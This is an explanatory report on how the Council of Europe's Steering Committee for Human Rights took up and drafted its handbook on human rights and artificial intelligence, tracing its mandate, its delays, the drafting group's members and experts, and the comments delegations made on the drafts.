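# How the Council of Europe Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH) took up artificial intelligence

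## What is the CDDH, and who tells it what to do?

The Steering Committee for Human Rights, known as the CDDH from its French name, is a committee of government experts at the Council of Europe. In November 2021 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, instructed it to write a handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence. The CDDH adopted the finished text at its plenary meeting in Strasbourg in the last week of November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025).

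The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, which mainly protects civil and political rights such as fair trial, private life and free expression. Every member state has ratified it, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy organisation. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has broken the Convention, and its judgments bind that state. The Convention's companion treaty, the European Social Charter, protects social and economic rights such as work, housing and health. No court enforces the Charter. States report on their compliance, and trade unions and other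 organisations can bring collective complaints against states that accept that procedure.

The Committee of Ministers consists of the foreign ministers of the 46 states, who meet about once a year. For the rest of the year their Deputies, who are the states' permanent representatives in Strasbourg, act in their name, so ambassadors usually take the Committee's decisions. The Committee also supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments.

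### The mandate

Article 17 of the Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, empowers the Committee of Ministers to set up committees. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) sets the common rules for them. No committee may work without terms of reference. For a steering committee like the CDDH, the Secretary General, who heads the organisation's staff, presents the terms and the Committee of Ministers approves them. The terms must include the committee's tasks, completion dates, membership and working methods, with the budget and number of staff attached. They may not run longer than the organisation's budget cycle.

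The Council of Europe's *Programme and Budget 2022-2025* (2021) contains the CDDH's terms of reference for those years. The CDDH is the first of 40 committees and subordinate bodies whose terms are listed there, covering subjects as varied as counter-terrorism, penology, blood transfusion and cosmetics.

The Council of Europe's four-page *Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH)* (2021) begins with the committee's broad duty to carry out the joint work of the member states' governments on human rights and give the Committee of Ministers legal advice on any question within the CDDH's competence. It then lists sixteen more specific tasks. The first half of one task is a "permanent priority" to make the Convention system work better, both in Strasbourg and inside the member states. The second half is to respond "at the normative and general policy levels" to challenges to human rights in European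 societies, which is where artificial intelligence belongs. The CDDH is primarily concerned with the Convention and its Court, and it takes up new subjects alongside that work.

The Ministers also gave the CDDH 21 numbered deliverables, each with a deadline. Eight were workshops, conferences or dialogues. Five were reports, four of them about how the Convention system works, such as how the Court's judges are selected. The others included draft recommendations on the environment and on labour trafficking, a toolkit for assessing how emergency measures affect human rights, and the legal instruments for the EU's accession to the Convention. The AI handbook was number 16 and the only handbook on the list.

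Formally, the Ministers instruct the CDDH, but in practice the CDDH also suggests ideas to them. It must hold a discussion every year to evaluate its activities and advise the Ministers and the Secretary General on future priorities, including what to drop. The Ministers had given firm approval to only the first two years of the 2022–2025 terms, and by June 2023 the Secretariat (the Council of Europe staff who serve the committee) had drafted their replacement. The Council of Europe's *Elements for the CDDH terms of reference 2024-2027* (2023) included proposals from the CDDH's Bureau, the small group of members that prepares its meetings.

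A later case, unrelated to AI, shows the loop clearly, with the CDDH receiving instructions that it had, to a fair extent, suggested itself. The CDDH wrote a report on how states were applying a recommendation against trade in goods used for torture and the death penalty, and included proposals for further work. The Deputies took note of the report and adopted decisions on the proposals. The Secretariat told the Council of Europe plenary in November 2025 that these decisions had led to three new deliverables in the CDDH's revised terms, with deadlines in 2026 and 2027.

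### Members, votes and meetings

Each government names one or more representatives "of the highest possible rank in the field of human rights", but each state has one vote. The Council of Europe pays the travel and subsistence expenses of one representative per state, and of two from the state that holds the chair. The second paid representative is probably why the budget provides for 47 members although the organisation has 46 member states. The figure for 2022 was 48, because Russia was a member until March of that year.

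Many others may sit in the room without a vote. They include:

- other parts of the organisation, among them the Parliamentary Assembly (national parliamentarians), the Court and the Commissioner for Human Rights;
- the European Union, and the observer states: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States;
- international bodies such as the UN human rights office;
- non-governmental observers, among them Amnesty International, the International Commission of Jurists, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European network of national human rights institutions.

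These participants can make proposals, which can go to a vote only if a member state sponsors them.

A steering committee decides by two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Two-thirds of the members must be present, which means 31 of the 46 states. If exactly 31 attend and all of them vote, 21 can adopt a text. If all 46 vote, it takes 31 votes to adopt a text and 16 to block it. Reopening a decision also requires a two-thirds majority.

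The CDDH may not always count votes. In November 2025 its plenary went through two long texts, the AI handbook and a study on impunity for serious human rights violations, and the meeting report contains no tally for either. Türkiye's representative stated that her government did not agree with the study's conclusions and recommendations. The CDDH still adopted the study, with some amendments, and included her statement in the report, so no single government has a veto.

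The CDDH meets in plenary twice a year for four days at a time. Its eight-member Bureau also meets twice a year, for two days. The Bureau helps the chair, oversees preparations and keeps work going between plenaries. Under the Council of Europe's rules of procedure, it may not make substantive decisions on the committee's behalf, and it may draft only occasionally and within limits. Committee members elect the chair by secret ballot for one year, renewable once.

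The CDDH's meetings are not public, but it must publish its documents, including meeting reports, unless it gives a specific reason for classifying them. The Secretariat drafts the reports, which focus on the committee's decisions. Readers can usually find out what the CDDH adopted and when, but much less often who argued for what.

### Drafting groups, staff and money

The CDDH meets in plenary for eight days a year, which is too little time for 46 delegations to write a long document together, so it gives the writing to drafting groups. Usually, the Ministers first decide that a text is needed and set a deadline. The plenary then adopts the group's terms of reference, elects its chair and picks the states whose experts will have their expenses paid. It picked ten states for both groups it set up in November 2025, one on new technologies at the Court and one on the right to vote. Other member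 states may send experts at their own expense, which is presumably harder for small ministries than for large ones.

The group meets several times and produces a draft. Under the rules, groups below the steering committee do not vote on substance. They make unanimous recommendations or, where that proves impossible, a majority recommendation with the dissenting opinions attached. The draft then goes to the plenary. Members send written amendments beforehand, and the committee works through the text section by section or paragraph by paragraph before adopting it.

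The Drafting Group on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence (CDDH-IA) was set up this way. It met five times between September 2024 and October 2025, according to the Council of Europe's website for the Handbook. The Ministers themselves approve the terms of reference for larger or longer-lived subordinate bodies, such as the CDDH's standing committee of experts on the Convention system, which was solely responsible for five of the 21 deliverables.

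The resources behind all this are small. The Council of Europe allotted the CDDH a secretariat of 3.5 senior and 2 support posts. The meeting budget looked like this:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary meetings | €136,400 | €135,700 |
| Bureau meetings | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Working groups | €129,000 | €169,000 |

These sums cover daily allowances, travel, interpretation, translation and printing. The plan was to keep them level for 2024 and 2025. The working-group line had to pay for every group the CDDH ran, so no part of it was a dedicated AI budget.

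### What kinds of text it produces

The Council of Europe's *Presentation of the CDDH* divides the committee's output by who adopts it. The CDDH drafts some texts for the Committee of Ministers, and these have no standing until the Ministers adopt them. They can be new conventions or protocols to existing ones, which bind the states that ratify them. More often they are recommendations or guidelines to member states, which carry the Ministers' authority but create no legal obligation.

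The CDDH issues reports, studies, toolkits and handbooks under its own authority, and they are final once the plenary has adopted them. It still sends them to the Ministers, who do not have to approve them. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report of the 103rd meeting* (2025), the short version that goes to the Deputies, lists both the AI handbook and the impunity study as sent "for information". Outsiders can easily miss the difference between these documents and recommendations, since both carry the Council of Europe's name and may cover similar subjects. But a government that ignores a recommendation is ignoring something its own foreign minister's committee adopted, while a CDDH handbook has only the authority of the experts who agreed on it.

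The committee also gives technical advice on recommendations from the Parliamentary Assembly. The Assembly cannot instruct the CDDH, but addresses its recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which may ask the CDDH for comments before replying. At the same November 2025 plenary, the CDDH adopted its *Comments adopted by the CDDH on Recommendation of the Parliamentary Assembly 2300* (2025), on artificial intelligence and migration, and sent them "for its consideration" to the Committee of Ministers, which had to reply to the Assembly.

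### The committees that prepared the AI treaty

Two other committees, not the CDDH, prepared the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the best-known part of its work on AI. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) worked from 2019 to 2021 and studied whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022 and negotiated the treaty. In June 2022 the Deputies told it to proceed quickly with a binding convention on general principles, open to states outside Europe. According to CAIDP, the 46 member states drafted the convention with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel.

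The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) describes the CAI as an ad hoc committee with one deliverable, the legal instrument, while the CDDH had 21. Governments were to send the CAI specialists in digital governance and the legal implications of AI, whereas the CDDH's members are human rights specialists. The CAI also had fewer staff than the CDDH, with one senior post and half a support post, but it was to hold four plenaries in 2023 to the CDDH's two.

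On paper, the two committees also had duties towards each other. The CAI was to give other committees guidance in line with the treaty it was negotiating. The CDDH was to advise other bodies so that their work reflected the Convention and the Court's case law. Both committees answered directly to the Ministers, and neither outranked the other.

The Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024. It requires its parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with those three values, with a more flexible obligation for private companies' use. The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026 (15 member states, five other states and the EU), of which only the EU had ratified it. The convention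 needs five ratifications, including three from member states, to enter into force, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

A new steering committee for digital technologies, the CDNET, has looked after the treaty since January 2026, so this is not the CDDH's job either, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

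## How did AI enter the CDDH's terms of reference?

The CDDH seems to have had an AI task before the Committee of Ministers told it to write a handbook, and it had already postponed that task once. The evidence is in the Council of Europe's *Report, 94th meeting* (2021), which covers the plenary of 15–18 June 2021. AI came up at that meeting because the Committee of Ministers had sent the CDDH five Parliamentary Assembly recommendations for possible comment, three of them about AI.

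### The comments on the Assembly's recommendations

The Assembly had adopted the three recommendations in 2020. Recommendation 2182 is about AI in policing and criminal justice, 2183 is about discrimination caused by AI, and 2185 is about AI in health care. In the first two, the Assembly asked the Ministers to consider these dangers when assessing whether Europe needed a legal framework for AI, the question CAHAI was then studying. In the third, it asked them to have the relevant Council of Europe bodies work on the risks of AI, particularly in health care.

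The CDDH agreed with most of this. It shared the Assembly's worry about "ethics shopping", in which AI development moves to countries with lower ethical standards. It repeated that the police and criminal courts of every member state must work within the Convention as the Court interprets it. In its comments on both 2182 and 2183, it also said, in the same words, that a handbook on human rights and AI would be "highly appropriate", but that the Ministers had received a proposal to postpone it until 2022–2025 to avoid duplicating the work of other Council of Europe bodies.

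In its comments on health care, the CDDH wrote that it had examined "its mandate in the field of human rights and AI" at its plenary of 14–16 December 2020, and that the work would be postponed until 2022. A committee can only postpone a mandate it already has, so AI was presumably in the CDDH's terms of reference for 2020–2021. If so, the discussions of 2021 were more about what form the work should take and when it should start than about whether the CDDH should work on AI.

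In the same comments on health care, the CDDH left out the handbook and offered three other ideas. It could update the Ministers' 2016 recommendation on human rights and business, write a report on what all the Council of Europe bodies involved were doing about AI to find where further work was needed, or write a toolkit on AI in health care with the bioethics committee. The handbook was the idea it repeated, but in June 2021 it was still one of several.

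The Secretariat drafted the comments, and the Bureau endorsed them with a few adjustments at its online meeting of 27–28 May (Council of Europe, *Report, 105th meeting*, 2021). Members had until 7 June to propose changes, and the plenary adopted the comments the following week. The plenary's report mentions an exchange of views but doesn't record the arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether any government cared much about the handbook.

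### How the task became a handbook

At the same Bureau meeting in May, the Secretariat presented draft terms of reference for 2022–2025 that included AI but no handbook. Under the draft, the CDDH was to "ensure follow-up work" on AI by 31 December 2024, in line with the organisation's decisions on common standards in that field. The plenary welcomed the draft in June, asking only for enough flexibility to respond to new priorities. At the same meeting, it adopted comments in favour of a handbook.

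The Secretariat had placed the AI item under a heading about non-binding instruments of the Committee of Ministers, such as declarations, recommendations and guidelines. The CDDH would have had to confirm the item in a mid-term review. Read literally, the heading could have led to a Ministers' recommendation on AI instead of a handbook. But the heading was loose, since it also covered follow-up work on a report about migrant children that ended in a guide, which the CDDH adopted itself and sent to the Ministers for information.

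The draft then went into the Secretary General's programme for the whole organisation, and the Deputies adopted the terms on 24 November 2021, at their 23–25 November budget meeting. By then the "follow-up work" had become a "Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence", with the same deadline. The Council of Europe's *Report, 95th meeting* (2021), on the CDDH plenary held that week, contains the final text but no explanation of the change.

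There is a clue in the deliverables on human rights in crises. The June draft had only one of these, an instrument based on the lessons of the pandemic. The November version had three:

- a report on how states derogate from the Convention, meaning that they formally suspend some of its obligations in an emergency;
- a toolkit for assessing how emergency measures affect human rights;
- the instrument itself.

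The CDDH had suggested these same three products in June, in its comments on the Assembly's recommendation about Covid-19. Whoever revised the terms over the summer and autumn apparently turned the committee's comments into deliverables. The AI handbook was probably added the same way, since it too was in the comments and missing from the draft. This is an inference, and the match is not perfect, because none of the three ideas from the health care comments were included.

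The CDDH did not get everything it asked for. In May the Bureau had suggested following up the Ministers' 2018 recommendation on protecting civil society, and the June draft included an event on it, but by autumn the event was gone. The Council of Europe's *Report, 106th meeting* (2021), on the Bureau's meeting of 21–22 October, records that Krista Oinonen of Finland asked to keep the subject on the agenda even without a deliverable. After June, either the Secretary General's staff or the Deputies (the reports do not identify which) had cut the event and made the AI item more definite.

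### What the Ministers instructed

The AI instruction is deliverable 16 of 21, listed only as "Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence" and due on 31 December 2024. The Ministers did not specify the handbook's readers, length or content, or how it should relate to the treaty that the CAI was about to negotiate. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the CDDH's sixteen main tasks.

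The mandate may have a second source. The first of the sixteen tasks is to follow up the decisions the foreign ministers took at their session of 21 May 2021, which Germany hosted from Hamburg by video link. A footnote cites four sets of decisions, under agenda items 2a, 2b, 2c and 3.

Item 2a covers forthcoming work and the Strategic Framework, the Secretary General's statement of priorities for the next four years. In it, the ministers encouraged two recommendations that the CDDH was preparing, on the environment and on labour trafficking, and asked for them by May 2022. It does not mention AI, and the closest reference is to setting standards on freedom of expression and digital technologies. Item 3, on the Convention system, does not cover AI either. The Secretariat attached only these two items to the CDDH's June report, so a member who relied on that appendix would not have found any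 AI decision from Hamburg.

The AI decision is under item 2b, "Human rights in the digital age". The ministers referred to the "ever-increasing importance of digital technologies and artificial intelligence" and to the Council of Europe's role in protecting human rights in a fast-changing field. The Deputies later quoted this passage in a published reply to the Assembly, answering a point about preparing a legally binding instrument. That suggests they understood it as a decision about new law rather than about a CDDH handbook.

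The Strategic Framework is a slightly more likely source of the AI item. In the June draft, the Secretariat linked the item to the framework's "key strategic priority" number 9 and to its third deliverable. That ties the CDDH's AI work to the Secretary General's priorities, though again the item referred to common standards. The adopted terms drop the link and keep only a general instruction to help carry out the priorities that fall within the CDDH's expertise.

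The Hamburg clause was also standard wording. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reproduces the CAI's terms of reference, which contain the same sentence, including its reference to the Secretary General's 2021 report on democracy. Because the Ministers gave the clause to different committees, it is weak evidence of what they wanted from any one of them. In practice, the CDDH's AI mandate was the single line in the list of deliverables.

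### Why the work started so late

In June 2021 the CDDH decided that at its November plenary it would organise new work on crises and on AI, through two groups then called CDDH-COVID and CDDH-INTEL. If it could not choose the members in November, it would at least name a chair for each group, so that the Secretariat had someone to contact while preparing the meetings.

By October the Bureau had separated AI from the crisis work. It wanted the crisis work to begin as soon as possible in 2022, but agreed that the scope and timetable for AI "should be defined once the CDDH has a clearer view" of the results to expect from CAHAI and other bodies. This is the closest thing to an official reason for the delay. The Council of Europe's *Draft annotated agenda and order of business* (2021) for November therefore proposed only a crisis group. The plenary set one up, with ten states and a Polish chair,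 and created no group on AI.

The CDDH was not well placed to follow CAHAI while it waited. It appoints members as contacts for other committees, and the agenda for the November meeting lists Tigran Galstyan of Armenia as its contact for CAHAI. The plenary revised the list that week, and the revised version shows the post as vacant. This may mean little, since CAHAI was due to finish within weeks and there was not much left to attend.

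At the November plenary the CDDH also endorsed a roadmap, prepared by the Secretariat, for the next four years. The decision on an AI group could wait until the end of 2022 or June 2023, after "a more thorough needs-assessment". The group, now called CDDH-AI, would meet four times between September 2023 and April 2025. The roadmap listed its product as "Handbook (or other work)", which left room for something else even though the Ministers settled on a handbook that same week.

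The CDDH planned to adopt the result in June 2025, six months after the deadline. It is odd for a committee to endorse a plan to be late at the same meeting where it takes up its new terms, but AI was not a special case. The roadmap had the same gap for all three crisis deliverables, which the Bureau had treated as urgent:

| Deliverable | Ministers' deadline | Planned adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Report on derogations | 31 December 2022 | June 2023 |
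| Toolkit on emergency measures | 31 December 2022 | June 2023 |
| Instrument on human rights in crises | 30 June 2023 | December 2023 |
| Handbook on AI | 31 December 2024 | June 2025 |

The AI deadline was also less firm than the other three. It fell in the provisional second half of the four-year terms, so the CDDH could expect another chance to discuss the date.

New terms of reference for 2024–2027 replaced the second half of the old ones and moved the Handbook's deadline to 31 December 2025. A document of 4 July 2024 gave the drafting group a one-sentence mandate and its final name, CDDH-IA, which follows the French word order. The group first met that September, a year later than planned in the roadmap. The CDDH adopted the Handbook eleven months after the original deadline and about five weeks before the revised one.

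The CDDH probably waited for the Framework Convention, which the Ministers had adopted seven weeks before the date on the group's mandate. That fits the committee's reasoning in 2021, when it did not want to define its own task until it could see what others would produce. But the Bureau's stated reason concerned CAHAI, whose work ended in 2021, and the roadmap scheduled the AI group to start in September 2023, without making this conditional on a treaty.

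A shortage of money and staff may also have mattered. The Secretariat wrote in the roadmap that new work on the Convention system could not begin before the end of 2022, partly for lack of both. In October 2021 the Bureau had asked for reassurance that the Secretariat would have enough people for its growing workload. With too few staff for all the deliverables, some work had to come last, and the handbook was an easy choice because no one urgently needed it.

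### Was duplication a good reason to wait?

The field was certainly crowded. In its comments the CDDH named, besides CAHAI:

- the committee on crime problems, which was studying whether an instrument on AI and criminal law was feasible;
- the committee on anti-discrimination, which planned an instrument on AI and equality in its 2022–2023 work;
- the committee on legal co-operation;
- the bioethics committee;
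- an expert committee on automated data processing and AI.

By November 2021 the bioethics committee had a consultant's draft study on how AI affects the doctor-patient relationship and was looking for members for its own AI drafting group. A general handbook with chapters on criminal justice, discrimination and health would have covered topics that three other committees were already working on.

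Still, the CDDH never wrote down which parts of a handbook would duplicate other work. It used the same sentence about duplication in its replies to a recommendation on policing and one on discrimination. Its case for the handbook was even weaker, as it called the handbook "highly appropriate" without explaining why.

The rest of the comments suggest a reason. The CDDH repeatedly referred to existing law, including the Convention, the Social Charter, the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine and the data protection treaty known as Convention 108. The other committees' projects that it described in any detail, on criminal law and on equality, were about possible new instruments. The CDDH was the obvious committee to explain how existing obligations apply to AI, which is a different job from negotiating new ones, because one of its standing tasks is to advise the rest of the organisation on the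 Convention.

The CDDH put its own case poorly in the comments on health care, where it wrote that states must respect the existing treaties "till a dedicated legal instrument on AI is adopted". Read literally, this would make a handbook on existing law a stopgap, and there would be little point in writing one after the treaty was finished. The wording is probably careless drafting, because a state's duties under the Convention do not lapse when it joins an AI treaty.

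The committee's work on the environment went in the opposite order, setting out the existing law before working on a new standard. At the June 2021 plenary it adopted the third edition of a manual on human rights and the environment, which collects principles from the Court's judgments and from the body that monitors the Social Charter. Its drafting group was to use the manual to prepare a recommendation. An AI handbook in 2022 could likewise have shown the treaty negotiators what the Convention already required of governments that use AI.

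The comparison is limited because a manual in its third edition draws on years of environmental case law, and there was presumably much less on AI in 2021. An early handbook would also have needed rewriting as soon as the treaty existed. The concern about duplication was therefore a good reason to co-ordinate with the other committees, but a weaker reason to leave the work until 2024. The CDDH had itself suggested a report on who was doing what, which would have addressed the duplication directly, but the 2022–2025 terms of reference did not include it as a deliverable.

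## Which delegations and staff shaped the work?

Sofia Kastranta of Greece and the CDDH's Secretariat probably shaped the Handbook more than anyone else. She prepared the text, and the Secretariat wrote the papers it grew out of. The United Kingdom, Germany, Czechia and Switzerland had the most visible influence among the other delegations, because they sent written comments on both drafts the group discussed in early 2025. Most of the 46 member states seem to have taken no part in the work until the draft reached the plenary.

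### The officers

Alfonso Brezmes of Spain chaired the drafting group, CDDH-IA. He is Spain's agent before the European Court of Human Rights, which means he defends the country in cases brought against it. At its first meeting, in September 2024, the group elected Tim Kolk, Estonia's agent before the Court, as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's report of that meeting. Brezmes chaired the first, second, fourth and fifth meetings, so Kolk had little need to stand in for him. Kolk also sat on the CDDH's Bureau, to which the plenary re-elected him in November 2025, and this gave the group a direct link to the committee's leadership.

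The group put off choosing a rapporteur, the member who prepares the text, until its second meeting. According to the Council of Europe's report of November 2024, it then appointed Kastranta, a legal counsellor at the Greek foreign ministry, by acclamation. It asked her to start with the introduction, the general section and three sectors: the administration of justice, health care and social services.

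Less than three months later, delegations were commenting on her first chapters. By April 2025 she had revised them and added four more sectors and a chapter on technical concepts, and the draft had at least 177 numbered paragraphs. That is a lot of text for one official with another job, so she presumably had help from the Secretariat, but the meeting reports credit the drafts to her alone.

### Who came to the meetings

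The attendance lists show 13 delegations at the first meeting, 16 at the second, and 14 at both the fourth and fifth. Nine states attended all four of these meetings: Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Norway, Poland, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Ten others attended at least one, bringing the total to 19 of the 46 member states.

France, Italy and Ukraine are the largest of the 27 states that do not appear. France remained interested in the CDDH, since it won a funded place in both new drafting groups of November 2025 and the chair of one of them. The Netherlands does not appear either, although the draft used the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show that human review does not prevent discrimination by itself. In that case, officials reviewed applications that a system had scored as high-risk.

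Many of the participants defend their governments before the European Court of Human Rights. At the first meeting, five of the 13 delegations (Czechia, Estonia, Georgia, Montenegro and Spain) sent someone from the office that does this work. Most of the others sent officials from justice or foreign ministries. Few members were technology specialists. Romania sent a secretary of state from its digitalisation ministry in November 2024, but a diplomatic attaché from its foreign ministry to the fourth and fifth meetings. Felicity Allen, who leads on technology and human rights at the British foreign ministry, attended the second and fourth meetings.

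Lawyers were a sensible choice for a handbook about what existing treaties require of governments. But a government agent's job is often to argue in court that the Convention requires less than the applicant claims, and an agent has some reason to dislike any sentence an applicant could later quote. The reports don't prove that this affected the drafting, although several of the British comments read as if it did.

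Azerbaijan was absent from the first two meetings, then sent two officials of its State Security Service to the fourth and a different pair to the fifth. According to the Council of Europe's report of the fourth meeting, in April 2025, Kastranta presented the section on law enforcement and public security there, which might explain the choice. The written compilations of February and March 2025 contain no comments from Azerbaijan, and the meeting reports do not record what its officials said. The United Kingdom also sent someone who worked on security, a lawyer from its foreign ministry's national security team, in November 2024.

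### What the Secretariat wrote

Alfonso de Salas was secretary of the CDDH until 2021. David Milner, head of the division that serves the committee, was its secretary during the drafting. Daniel Pap, an administrator in the same division, was secretary of CDDH-IA and presumably did most of the daily work. He had left that post by October 2025, when the group thanked its "former Secretary" at its fifth meeting, according to the Council of Europe's report. The attendance list names no successor, and only Milner and an assistant attended from the division.

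Secretariat staff wrote the first version of nearly everything the group discussed before Kastranta's drafts existed. They prepared a discussion paper for the first meeting, and the group relied partly on it to decide the Handbook's legal basis and readership. The group then told Brezmes and the Secretariat to prepare an outline. In November the group revised the outline and named four more sectors that the Handbook might cover, but only democratic processes became a section. The Secretariat also drafted the questionnaire to member states, which the group revised and endorsed.

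The Secretariat also summarised what the experts had told the group. When the group adopted the draft in October 2025, it left the final editorial revision to the Secretariat, in consultation with Brezmes and Kastranta.

The delegations could change any of these papers and changed at least two, so the staff did not necessarily decide the content. But a group that meets for three days at a time tends to keep whatever it does not have time to question, so whoever writes the first version has a lot of influence.

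### Experts and observers

The group heard outside experts at each of its first four meetings:

| Meeting | Guests |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Academics and AI researchers; members or staff of the Council of Europe's bodies on AI, generative AI and free expression, data protection, and AI in the courts |
| November 2024 | A lawyer from the Court, an adviser to the Commissioner for Human Rights, and a member of the bioethics committee's AI drafting group |
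| February 2025 | Independent experts; the Council of Europe's Criminal Justice Division and education committee; Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission; the UN human rights office |
| April 2025 | Rafael Bustos Gisbert, a Spanish law professor and member of the Venice Commission, which advises states on constitutional law |

The choice of outside experts followed the drafting plan. In November 2024 the group asked the Secretariat to find speakers on law enforcement, migration, work and education, the four sectors that Kastranta had yet to draft. The bodies named in the Council of Europe's *Summary of exchange of views with experts of the 3rd meeting* (2025) fit that request fairly well. Bustos Gisbert's paper, the only one in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of written contributions and presentations received from experts* (2025) for the fourth meeting, is about AI and elections. At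 that meeting, the group also gave guidance on what the new section on democratic processes should contain.

An expert's point can rarely be traced into the text, but one clear case is the explainability passage in the March 2025 draft. The passage noted that even AI experts have difficulty understanding how some systems produce their outputs, and a footnote cited points that Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute, had made to the group.

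Miriam Kullmann had a larger role than the other guests. She is a professor of labour law at Utrecht University and a member of the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors the European Social Charter. She spoke at the first meeting. In November 2024 the group decided that it needed more expertise on economic and social rights, and told Brezmes and the Secretariat to engage her as a consultant. The group probably lacked this expertise because so many of its members were agents before the Court, which does not deal with the Charter. Kullmann attended the fourth and fifth meetings online. The meeting reports do not identify which passages she wrote or changed.

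Two non-governmental bodies attended fairly regularly. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which brings together the official but independent human rights bodies of European countries, came to the second, fourth and fifth meetings. So did the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. The UN Refugee Agency and the fundamental rights office of Frontex, the EU's border agency, came in April 2025, when the group first examined the section on immigration and border control. No technology company appears on any of the four attendance lists, even though the draft had a section on business and human rights.

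According to the Council of Europe's report of the June 2025 plenary, the plenary told the group to ask the other Council of Europe committees, when sending them the final draft, whether its approach was consistent with their own work on AI. The request reflected the earlier concern about duplication.

### The questionnaire to member states

The questionnaire could also have given the states outside the group some influence. The group wanted for the Handbook real examples of AI in use, and it wanted to know how national legal systems were dealing with the human rights problems. It set 27 January 2025 as the deadline for replies.

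The Secretariat compiled the replies and made a table of the national court cases they mentioned. In April 2025 the group discussed the compilation again and put off deciding what to do with the replies until the Secretariat could provide more information. The report of that meeting does not give the number of replies or the reason for the group's hesitation. The replies were not on the agenda in October, when the group finished the draft. Some examples may have reached the text through Kastranta, but the reports do not record a decision to use the replies.

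### What happened to the delegations' comments

The meeting reports never attribute a change in the text to a particular delegation, so the written comments are better evidence of influence. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025), dated 3 February, contains the first set, from six delegations: Czechia, Germany, Greece, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom made about 40 marginal comments, Germany six, and Switzerland and Türkiye five each.

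Four of the six delegations commented again in March, this time on a revised draft. The second Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025), dated 28 March, therefore shows what had happened to some of the earlier requests. In several cases the revision closely matches a request, but this does not prove influence, because another delegation may have made the same point at the meeting in between.

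Germany objected to the term "high-risk" in the February draft, which described the Framework Convention as enabling bans or moratoria on "high-risk AI applications". Germany, itself an EU member, pointed out that the category comes from the EU's AI Act and is not in the treaty, and that many of the non-EU states that negotiated the treaty reject it. By March the sentence referred instead to uses of AI that a state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

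Czechia and Türkiye wanted to correct the passage on national security. The February draft listed national security, research and national defence as exempt from the treaty. Czechia warned that this wrongly suggested that the authorities could act without restriction in security matters, and proposed a sentence on their obligations under the Convention, the Charter and the case law. Türkiye noted that the treaty excludes defence outright but excludes the other two only on certain conditions. The March draft adopted Türkiye's distinction and made the security exemption conditional on respect for international law, including human rights law. It used wording close to the treaty's own instead of the Czech sentence, but its introduction now stressed that the Convention and the Charter still apply in areas that the treaty does not cover.

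The British comments were more consistent in their aim, which was to make the Handbook sound less like a statement of what governments must do. The United Kingdom asked that the Handbook explain how standards "may apply" to AI instead of how they "apply", and that policymakers "consider" the overlap between public and private actors, because "address" felt "too prescriptive". The March draft included both changes. The United Kingdom also objected to the statement that the Convention and the Charter "remain fully applicable" to AI, and suggested "remain relevant". The March draft had "remain applicable", which looks like a good compromise, since a treaty that is only relevant might not be binding.

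Other British requests were harder to satisfy. In February the United Kingdom asked for a clearer statement that the Handbook was only one way for states to meet their obligations. It made much the same request in March, so Kastranta had evidently not satisfied it. It also said that it would not recognise a business as having human rights. This is difficult to reconcile with the Convention system, in which companies can bring cases to the Court and the first protocol protects the property of "every natural or legal person".

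The Conference of INGOs, by contrast, called the February draft "generally inconclusive" and doubted that member states would learn anything new from it. The British edits made the text more cautious, so on these points at least, the group moved away from what the organisations wanted. ENNHRI may have had more influence. It sent comments in February and is the most likely source of a change in the March version, which named national human rights institutions as an example of oversight mechanisms. The February draft had mentioned such mechanisms only in general terms.

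By March, Germany had become one of the most active commentators, and many of its proposals were about the benefits of AI. For instance, it wanted the health section to mention that generative AI could help patients understand a treatment before consenting to it. The Czech comments came from an agent's office and were mostly about case law and rights missing from the text. At the October meeting, the group had two further compilations of written comments and amended the text again before adopting it.

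### Türkiye's reservation

The only formal disagreement on record came at the end, when the plenary went through the draft in November 2025. Türkiye's representative stated that her government had reservations about the use of the concept of gender in the text. The Council of Europe's report of the plenary records her statement. According to the report, the reservation does not appear in the Handbook itself "due to the nature of the Handbook".

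The report does not explain that phrase. It probably means that governments enter reservations to limit their commitments, and a handbook does not commit them to anything. A footnote recording one state's objection would also have looked odd in a practical guide for officials.

The objection fits Türkiye's wider policy. In 2021 it withdrew from the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, which defines gender in terms of socially constructed roles. But Türkiye does not seem to have pressed the point in writing while the group was drafting. In its comments of February 2025, it reproduced a paragraph that included the words "gender equality" and proposed several changes, but none to those words. Gender equality was on the group's agenda at its first, second, fourth and fifth meetings, all of which Türkiye attended, and the reports of those meetings record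 no objection.

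## What did the work produce, and what force does it have?

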